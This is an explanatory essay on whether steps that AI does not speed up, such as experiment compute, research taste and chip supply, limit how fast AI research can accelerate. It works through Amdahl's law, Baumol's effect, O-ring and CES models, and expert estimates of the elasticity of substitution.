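# How Unautomated Steps Limit the Speedup of AI Research

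## What steps does AI research consist of, and which could hold it back?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, writing the code to test them, gathering data, running experiments and designing better hardware. Leading AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now give a growing share of this work to their own AI models. This could create a feedback loop in which better models do better research and so produce still better models, faster each time.

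Whether the loop can run like that depends partly on the steps that AI does not speed up. If writing the code takes minutes instead of days but the experiment still takes three weeks to run, each loop still takes at least three weeks. Computer scientists call the general principle Amdahl's law. A step that the process needs, and that other steps cannot easily replace, is a bottleneck or weakest-link task.

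There is no settled account of what AI researchers do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and collect datasets. The company also has to raise money, hire people and buy or rent hardware. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is more detailed. It lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it alone). Epoch AI built the list from the literature and brainstorming, and calls the ratings subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow, which a list of human tasks would miss.

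### Following one idea through a company

Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word of a text to the others, and the computation required grows steeply as texts get longer. Suppose a researcher suspects that a "sparse" version, which skips most of these comparisons, would need much less computation with little loss of quality.

Choosing which idea to pursue mainly takes the attention of experienced people. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six stressed planning and hypotheses, though their descriptions suggest that these take little time compared with implementation. The hard part is choosing well, a skill researchers call taste. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested models' taste for *When AI builds itself*. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken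 a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But these moments were selected because the human had gone astray. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that models' taste is improving but was still well short of a good researcher's at their best.

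Next the researcher needs code. In 2024 all of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as slow, and all correctly expected these tasks to be automated first. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. AI-written code tends to be sloppier and less well understood, according to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of best guesses from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. This often does not matter much for small, self-contained experiments.

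Finished code then has to wait for a machine to run it. Experiment compute is the computing power that a company spends on testing research ideas, as opposed to training a final model or serving customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes researchers and compute as dependent on each other, since researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useless without researchers to supply experiments worth running. Faster coding can therefore just lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. One of five AI company researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) said that a backlog already existed, and most of the five named the runtime of experiments as the main constraint. Compute can't be automated because it isn't a task. An AI system doing research can choose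 better experiments or design ones that need less compute, but it can't replace the computation itself, and it needs compute to run.

Our researcher first trains a few tiny models with sparse attention. AI helps a great deal here, since most of the work in a small experiment is coding. It helps less with larger tests, because most of the bugs are gone by then and the main requirements are compute and calendar time. A person or an AI system also has to watch the run, catch problems as they appear and keep thousands of chips working.

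Some methods work only at scale. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Results from small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the floor and ceiling of performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week, but the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Companies therefore run near-frontier experiments, which are tests whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run. Because small tests can't fully replace them, these experiments are a leading candidate for a bottleneck.

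Sparse attention should help most on long documents, so the researcher also needs these for training and testing. Preparing such data takes human attention and compute, and AI can produce or filter much of it. At the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Other ideas need data that can only be collected by running a physical system, such as a robot or a fusion reactor. One interviewee at Forethought thought that the best use of abundant AI labor in such fields would be building laboratories that give physical feedback faster.

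Once the results come back, someone has to decide what they mean. This takes little besides attention, but mistakes have serious consequences. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that when an AI agent reports that a new architecture failed, the architecture may be bad or the agent may have made an error. Until agents are reliable enough to rule out the second explanation, a person must check. A subtler failure is to run an experiment correctly and discover at the end that the question was misguided. One researcher told Forethought that avoiding such failures would make research significantly more efficient.

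If sparse attention passes, the company decides whether to put it into its next large training run. That run ties up a great deal of compute for a long time, so a wrong choice is hard to reverse. This decision again requires taste, but also authority to commit money and a balance between several teams' priorities. Epoch AI divided such tasks more finely, for example into whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how automatable they are. Testing can't easily settle that disagreement, since as of January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for ideation or for research strategy and leadership. Organization may slow research here too. One of Forethought's interviewees believed that executives can be informational bottlenecks and that a company of AI workers might coordinate far better, but also guessed that the exceptional experiments behind most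 progress already go ahead regardless.

The run needs chips, and their supply depends mostly on factors outside the company. Chip factories, power grids and the connections between chips expand at their own pace, and Anthropic lists each of them as a possible binding constraint. Better AI can help a company earn the money to buy more chips, and perhaps help design better ones, but it cannot quickly build a chip factory.

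### Three meanings of "speedup"

If a bakery's bakers start to work four times as fast, the bread still needs the same time in the oven, so the shop turns out perhaps twice as many loaves. If part of the bakery's growth has come from opening new branches, and the builders work no faster than before, the business grows less than twice as fast. The same change can therefore be described as a speedup of four times, two times or less than two times, depending on whether one measures the bakers' work, the number of loaves or the growth of the business.

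In AI research, the bakers' pace corresponds to labor uplift, which is how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, to match what they achieve with AI. This definition follows Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which calls it serial labor acceleration. People often answer an easier question, which is how long their current work would take without AI. That inflates the figure, because they have shifted towards tasks at which AI is especially good, including some of low value. Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but coding is only part of their job, as Kwa (2026) points out.

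Labor uplift also differs from parallel labor, which means more workers or AI copies working at normal speed. Ten times the staff is usually worth much less than the same staff working ten times as fast. Trammell (2026) gives one reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams that make the same discovery have mostly wasted half their effort, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles the output.

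The loaves correspond to software progress, which means improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same computing power. A software progress speedup is how many times faster these improvements come. Researchers often express the gains as effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from software. If sparse attention lets a company reach the same performance with half the computation, its existing chips provide twice the effective compute. Software progress usually faces diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. A boost to researchers can therefore raise the pace for a while, but the effect can fade unless the boost keeps growing.

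An AI progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve, counting both software progress and growth in computing power. If chips don't arrive any sooner, this speedup is smaller than the software speedup.

Redwood Research estimates that a labor uplift of 4, with experiment compute unchanged, would make software progress about 2.15 times as fast. It attributes roughly two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so AI progress overall would be about 1.75 times as fast. These weights are informed guesses, and Redwood notes that plausible alternatives change the answer a good deal. The estimate also ignores diminishing returns. By the same reasoning, an engineering speedup of 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic in early April 2026 translated into an estimated AI progress speedup of only 1.15 to 1.2. The 1.6 figure is narrower than labor uplift because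 engineering is only one part of research labor.

Mixing up these quantities leads to confusion about whether a company has crossed a safety threshold. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy concerns overall capabilities progress going twice as fast, plausibly because of AI. An employee survey reporting fourfold output does not show whether a company has crossed that threshold.

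### Why experts read the same evidence differently

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

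In the scenario Toner and colleagues call "explosion", AI takes over a rising fraction of research, raising productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then far more, and the faster progress soon makes it possible to automate the tasks that had been hard to automate. "Fizzle" starts the same way, but the research yields too little for the gains to keep compounding. Under "Amdahl's law", AI writes the code and runs the experiments but cannot devise new research programs or operate data centers, so progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved. In the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people would remain central even though progress could be very fast.

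Forethought's interviews with five researchers show how much estimates vary even within one profession. The interviewers described a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the cognitive labor, while compute grew at its usual rate. The researchers thought AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast. Both camps can cite these estimates, since all are far below 900 but the highest would fit sixty years of progress into three. However, the sample was small, came from the interviewers' own contacts, and dates from March 2024, before AI agents did much research work.

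Those who expect a large acceleration doubt that the steps humans still do are as different from the automated ones as they seem. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well, and that models may acquire taste as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Sceptics reply that the tasks automated so far are systematically different because they are unusually easy to specify and check. On that view, automating them quickly means that research sooner reaches a step AI can't do.

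More data may not settle this. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard in 2025, people who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress saw a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. A similar dispute has formed over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes about 80% of the measured acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half once growth in experiment compute is counted. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to ideas and finally to strategy. However, clear evidence about the final stages may appear only shortly before full automation.

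## Why can a small unautomated remainder limit the whole?

Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and AI makes coding instantaneous. If each project still needs the same amount of other work, they finish projects twice as fast. Better coding models can't increase that speedup, because coding already takes no time. Computer scientists and economists have developed several versions of this argument since the 1960s, which differ in how strictly the work needs each step and in whether people and resources can move from the fast steps to the slow ones. Depending on these assumptions, instantaneous coding could leave research no faster, double its pace, quadruple it, or speed it up without limit.

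### Two arguments from 1967

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, doubted the then popular plan of building faster computers from many processors working in parallel. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in real computing jobs were data management, or "housekeeping", which computers apparently had to execute one after another. Special-purpose design might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one, however many processors worked on the rest.

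Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that people now use. If a fraction s of the work is sequential and N processors share the rest, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. Even a small s limits the speedup severely. With 1,024 processors and 1% of the work sequential, the machine runs only 91 times as fast as a single processor.

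In the same year, the economist William Baumol reached a closely related result. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into activities whose productivity keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities whose productivity can hardly rise. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of players' labor, and playing it faster would make the performance worse. But musicians' wages have to roughly keep up with factory wages, or the musicians will leave. So the cost of a concert rises without limit relative to the cost of manufactured goods.

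What happens next depends on demand. If people keep splitting their spending between the two products in the same proportions, they buy ever less of the slow product relative to the fast one, and it may almost vanish. Baumol thought this had happened to stately houses, which took too much labor to run. If people instead insist on having the same quantity of one product relative to the other, labor has to move into the slow activity until nearly everyone works there, and growth tends towards zero.

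This second case is equivalent to Amdahl's law. If half the workers start in each activity and the fast one becomes ten times as productive, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and ten of every eleven workers end up in the slow activity. Output can never more than double, however productive the fast activity becomes. Amdahl was interested in how much output the slow part allows, while Baumol was interested in how much labor and money it absorbs.

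### From O-rings to a general formula

A step can also limit the whole because people do it badly rather than slowly. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather caused one of them, a rubber seal called an O-ring, to malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply. A task's quality is the share of the product's full value that remains after a worker performs the task. If a product needs ten tasks and workers do each at 95% quality, the product has about 60% of its full value. If one task is done at 50%, the product can't exceed half its full value, even if the other nine are done perfectly.

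Kremer also assumes that quantity can't make up for quality within one production process, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. If research taste works like that, a thousand AI agents with mediocre taste would not replace one researcher with very good taste. Kremer finds that when tasks follow one another, the most reliable workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys the most earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, while Rembrandt painted the face and hands. AI companies have a similar reason to keep their best people deciding what goes into a large training run, even after agents do most of the preceding work.

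Few real steps are as unforgiving as an O-ring, so economists want a formula in which the degree of dependence can vary. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ it is

Y = [a·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, a is the weight of the first input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the first input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second, a cost-minimizing producer will use about σ% more of it relative to the second. At σ = 0, the producer uses the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, X₁^a · X₂^(1−a), in which doubling one input always raises output by the same percentage. When σ is below 1, the inputs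 are complements, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one input if the other is fixed. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and either input alone can produce output. Some authors write ρ for the exponent (σ−1)/σ, so that σ = 1/(1−ρ).

Jones then compares two economies. One spreads its workers and machines according to a fixed rule, however productive each activity is. The other lets them move to where they are worth most. With strict complements, the first economy's output depends on its least productive activity. The second sends extra workers and machines to that activity, so its output depends on the harmonic mean of the productivities, an average that gives extra weight to low values. For two activities with productivities of 10 and 1, the minimum is 1 and the harmonic mean is about 1.8, so the less productive activity limits output less in the second economy.

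The same difference matters in AI research, where researchers can move their own time to whatever is holding them up but can't turn spare hours into chips. The two situations have different formulas, which people often confuse.

### When people can move their time

Let β be the share of working time that researchers spend on the tasks AI will speed up. Assume they divide their time so that moving an hour between these tasks and their other work would gain nothing. When AI makes these tasks g times as fast, the best division of time changes, and researchers adjust until an extra hour is again worth the same on both kinds of work.

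With a CES function, the adjustment multiplies the ratio of time on the fast tasks to time on the slow tasks by g^(σ−1). When σ is below 1 this factor is less than 1, so time flows towards the slow tasks. Putting the new division of time back into the production function gives

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the labor uplift defined earlier, or how much more research the same people get done. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, 1/(β/g + 1 − β). As σ approaches 1, it approaches g^β.

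If β = 0.5 and g = 10, AI speeds up half of the work tenfold. The labor uplift U is then about 1.8 at σ = 0, 2.3 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1. As g grows without bound, U approaches (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) for any σ below 1, which is 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, U also grows without bound.

The limit is 4, even though the slow half of the work is no faster than before, because two separate doublings multiply. Researchers who no longer spend time on the fast tasks have twice as many hours for the slow ones. Each of those hours is also more productive, because it comes with unlimited fast work. A researcher with unlimited code can build better tools, automate the analysis and test side questions that used to be too much trouble. The extra code doubles the value of each slow hour at σ = 0.5 but adds nothing at σ = 0.

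### When the other input is fixed

Now let the second input be something that nobody can produce by working on it, such as this month's supply of experiment compute. AI multiplies research labor by g, and the compute stays as it is. Output then follows the plain CES function:

Y = [s·g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the ceiling is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Here s is labor's share of total cost before the change, for a company that had balanced its spending on the two. This ceiling is lower than the one in the previous case by a factor of 1/(1−s), because the gain from moving people to the slow part has disappeared.

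The table sets the two cases side by side, with half of the time or cost on the part that AI speeds up.

| σ | Time can move: gain at g = 10 | Time can move: limit | Time can move: share of time on slow tasks at g = 10 | Other input fixed: gain at g = 10 | Other input fixed: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 76% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | 50% | 3.2 | none |

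An AI company faces both cases, one after the other. Suppose coding is half of researchers' work and AI makes it ten times as fast. With σ = 0.5 between coding and other tasks, labor uplift is 2.3. If labor and experiment compute have equal weight, compute is fixed, and σ between them is also 0.5, research output rises by a factor of only about 1.4. These weights are illustrative. There is also no reason to expect the two elasticities to be equal, since the first describes how well extra code makes up for scarce thinking and the second describes how well extra researchers make up for scarce chips. Estimates of the second vary widely.

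People often argue about bottlenecks without saying which case they are assuming. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an earlier essay that applied Baumol's reasoning to AI, describes an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. It suggests that writing 100 times as fast might only double the economy. That is about right if the two sectors start equal in size, writers can become builders and σ is close to 0. If writers can become builders but σ is 0.5, the economy would more than triple. If they can't, it would roughly double at σ = 0.5 and not grow at all at σ = 0.

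### How Baumol's effect differs from a hard cap

Baumol's point was that a slow step takes a growing share of cost and labor, although people sometimes use "Baumol effect" to mean that the step puts a ceiling on output. The share grows whenever σ is below 1, long before output gets near any ceiling. In the example with σ = 0.5, researchers go from spending half of their time on the slow tasks to about three quarters, while getting 2.3 times as much done. A visitor to the company would find nearly everyone reviewing results and arguing about what to try next, and might conclude that AI had achieved little.

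The growing share can be good for the people who do the slow tasks. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Their many other tasks became more valuable as reading scans got easier.

A hard cap on the level of output exists only if the slow step doesn't improve at all. If the slow step improves a little each year, output can keep rising forever, but its growth rate eventually falls to roughly that of the slow step. A bottleneck therefore need not stop progress in AI research. If a company's experiments can't get any faster but its supply of compute keeps growing, the limit on its research output rises every year.

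### Bottlenecks in producing ideas

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same reasoning to research itself. In its model, finding new ideas takes many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Machines do a fraction β of these tasks, and researchers divide their time among the rest. As machines become more plentiful, the automated tasks stop limiting the output of ideas, which then depends on the researchers. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

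If β rises once and then stays constant, research gets a one-time boost. In the standard version of the model, where discoveries get harder to find, the long-run growth rate doesn't change. The boost equals the limit of U above, (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks makes each researcher as productive as 4, automating 90% as productive as 100, and automating 99% as productive as 10,000. At σ = 0, the corresponding numbers are 2, 10 and 100.

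Every time the remainder halves, researchers become at least twice as effective. Although the remainder still limits the whole, if AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the effective research force grows exponentially with the same number of people, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every research task, ideas lead to more machines and machines to more ideas. In the model, output then becomes infinite in finite time, as long as earlier discoveries make later ones easier. No real economy could do that, but the result shows that automating the last few percent of tasks can matter more than automating all the others.

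### Would infinite software make the US only 2% richer?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify the argument with US data going back to 1950. For their best-known result, they suppose that everything software now does becomes infinitely productive. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with σ = 0.5 and all else fixed, the ceiling formula above gives 1/(1 − 0.02), a GDP gain of about 2%. They think a σ of 0.3 fits the economy better, which lowers the gain to under 1%.

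They repeat the calculation for all cognitive work a person could do remotely on a computer, which they take to be about a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, by half at σ = 0.5, and to more than three times its present level at σ = 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can observe directly.

Their main evidence that σ is low is indirect. Studies of how easily machines replace workers in the whole economy mostly find values between about 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the value for individual tasks must be lower still. They also note that the share of national income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, businesses would have spent a rising share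 on them as they got cheaper. Jones makes the same point in an essay with the same title as his talk. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive and still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

The 2% figure is correct, but only for the second case above, where nothing moves to the remaining work. If everyone whose work became unnecessary could do the remaining work equally well, the first formula would apply, and automating a third of GDP at σ = 0.3 would raise output by nearly 80% instead of less than 20%. Not all accountants would make good electricians, so the actual gain probably lies between the two. The figure also covers only what software does today, leaving out tasks that infinitely good software would soon take on, such as controlling robots. And it doesn't apply to AI research, where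 coding takes far more than 2% of researchers' time.

Software can also take on new tasks, and the rest of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about how quickly this happens. They estimate that the US has automated about 2% of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950. If automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Most growth therefore came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. If AI research is similar, a model that keeps getting better at coding will matter less than one that starts to choose experiments.

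They then simulate the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026. It then explodes before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If people permanently keep a few percent of tasks, growth first accelerates and then falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve. Under the historical pattern, futures with and without this remainder look the same for about 75 years, so we can't tell from present growth rates whether people will always have to do some tasks.

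The historical estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones and Tonetti had an AI research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool found, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call their paper preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times.

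### Is the remainder really fixed?

These formulas all assume a fixed list of tasks, but in practice people drop steps that become too expensive or find another way to get the same result. Coey (2025) argues that large productivity gains in one sector create strong incentives to develop substitutes for what the slow sector produces. Baumol allowed for this too. Live music can't become more productive, but recordings and broadcasts are close substitutes for it. A research team whose large experiments take weeks might use its abundant AI labor to get better at predicting their results from small experiments. It might also stop reviewing experiment code that it will run once and throw away.

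Whether a step can be dropped depends on why it was there. Dropping a check saves time until something goes wrong, and at an O-ring step the harm from that failure outweighs all the time saved. Automation can also add steps, such as reviewing large amounts of AI-written code. Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by defining tasks broadly. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first with hand tools, then with oxen and later with tractors. On this view, the essential research task is finding out whether an idea works at scale. Running a near-frontier experiment is one way to do that, and someone may discover a cheaper one. Much of the disagreement about the size of the remainder comes from differences in how people describe it.

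Time shares are also an unreliable guide to what research requires. A team may spend a fifth of its time in meetings because meetings expand to fill that time. It may plan experiments very carefully because code used to take a long time to write, and plan less once a failed attempt wastes almost no time. The share also has to date from before the speedup. At σ = 0, a team that used to spend half its time coding and now codes ten times as fast spends only 9% of its time on coding. Someone who measured the share at that point would be right to conclude that even faster coding would add at most 10% to the team's speed, but wrong to conclude that AI coding had never been worth much. People can misread the small share of income that goes to computers in the same way.

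Gustafson raised a version of this objection against Amdahl's law. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics and engineering programs on 1,024 processors. The sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the team reported speedups of more than 1,000. People who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem in the same time rather than the same problem faster. Almost all of the extra work can run in parallel, so the sequential part shrinks as a share of the whole.

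The objection works well for physics simulations, where users want a finer grid, but it is weaker for research. Gustafson measured how long the new, larger job would have taken on the old machine. Asking researchers the same question about their own work inflates their estimates of labor uplift. Suppose researchers still spend half their time coding, but AI makes them ten times as fast at it. Without AI, their week's work would have taken five and a half weeks. But they would not have chosen to write all that code by hand, and even at σ = 1 the week's work is worth only 3.2 times as much as before.

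The most serious challenge to the argument is that AI may soon remove the remainder. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects automation to move faster. The historical rate of 2% a year comes from machines that each did one thing. AI systems now learn in ways that transfer between tasks, and the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture this. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as running a kindergarten or rewiring an old building. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

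That forecast depends on capable general-purpose robots arriving around the end of this decade, which is far from certain. But for research done on computers, the criticism of the historical rate is persuasive. Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in under two years, and nothing in the US economy since 1950 suggests that tasks can be automated that quickly. Judgement about what to try may not be automated at the same pace.

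Bayesian Investor also claims, too strongly, that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. If an AI company automated every research task, labor would no longer be scarce, and the ceiling in the first formula would disappear. But research would still need experiment compute, so the ceiling in the second formula, for a fixed input, would remain and matter even more. The blogger expects limits of this kind after 2030, especially from energy.

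## Can more AI labor make up for limited experiment compute?

Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, so a company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could choose and design their experiments better, but only up to a point. After that, the pace of research would depend on compute, and diminishing returns would slow it over time.

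The main objection to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving its software without more hardware, is that limited experiment compute would hold it back. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this objection in economic terms. If software progress needed only researchers' effort, Epoch AI would consider such an explosion about as likely as not. But if research labor and experiments are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution σ between the two, so it used 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, Epoch AI argues, the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

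Epoch AI also notes that, among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Its earlier post, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, suggests the two are linked because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. But this pattern is weak evidence that compute drives progress, since companies in a well-funded field will buy chips and hire researchers at the same time.

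Some people at the labs report the same shortage. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini program, who guessed that ten times the compute would make the program about five times as fast. If the relation is roughly Cobb-Douglas with constant returns, that guess implies exponents of about 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labor, so ten times as many researchers would only double the program's speed.

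Inference Magazine adds that AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. It concludes that a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. This goes too far, because AI researchers need little compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough estimate from the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate each day. If a day of research work takes half a million tokens, that is enough to do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. One percent of this capacity would still supply 200,000 of them, provided that expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models. A company could therefore have plenty of AI researchers and still use nearly all of its research chips for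 experiments.

### From an elasticity to a ceiling speed

The ceiling speed is the fastest that software could progress with unlimited cognitive labor but a fixed amount of another input, here compute. Tom Davidson calculates it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the CES formula for a fixed input, written with ρ instead of σ and with equal weights on labor and compute. When ρ is negative, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace.

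The table also gives the pace at two finite amounts of labor. Its last column repeats the calculation with a weight of two thirds on compute.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labor | Pace with 1,000× labor | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, compute weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
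| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | none |

The manufacturing estimate implies a ceiling between 5 and 6. Estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from roughly 2 to 100. Modest differences in ρ therefore change the ceiling enormously, though they hardly affect the gain from the first tenfold increase in labor. These figures leave out diminishing returns, which would slow the pace again once it neared the ceiling.

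Forethought thinks the most likely range for ρ in AI research is −0.2 to 0, and argues that within this range compute would hardly matter until labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. This slightly understates the effect of limited compute, since a thousand times the labor speeds up research by a factor of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0. The weights matter as much as ρ does. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives an estimate of 59% to 75% for the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than to researchers. A compute share of two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

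AI progress may not take off even if limited compute imposes no hard ceiling. In a fully automated company, progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. Ho and Whitfill estimate from the history of several fields of AI that it does, though with wide uncertainty. But under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0), extra labor without extra compute has only a third of that effect if compute's share is two thirds, which brings all of their central estimates below the threshold. Forethought also starts from ρ = 0 but finds returns comfortably above the threshold.

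### Are factories a good guide to AI research?

Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and Forethought points out that nobody has tested the CES formula over anything like that range. It also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Jones has suggested that a business with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but eventually invents ways to do so. If fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks, the higher long-run value of σ might apply almost immediately.

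These are good reasons to distrust a σ of 0.7, but they don't show that the true value is higher. Nobody has tested the formula with a thousand times the labor, and it could just as well be too optimistic at that scale. Working out how to reorganize research also takes some experiments. For example, researchers have to compare small experiments with large ones to learn which small ones they can trust, and this uses the compute they are trying to save. Enough AI systems could in principle replace an experiment by working through the neural network's arithmetic themselves, but they also run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment.

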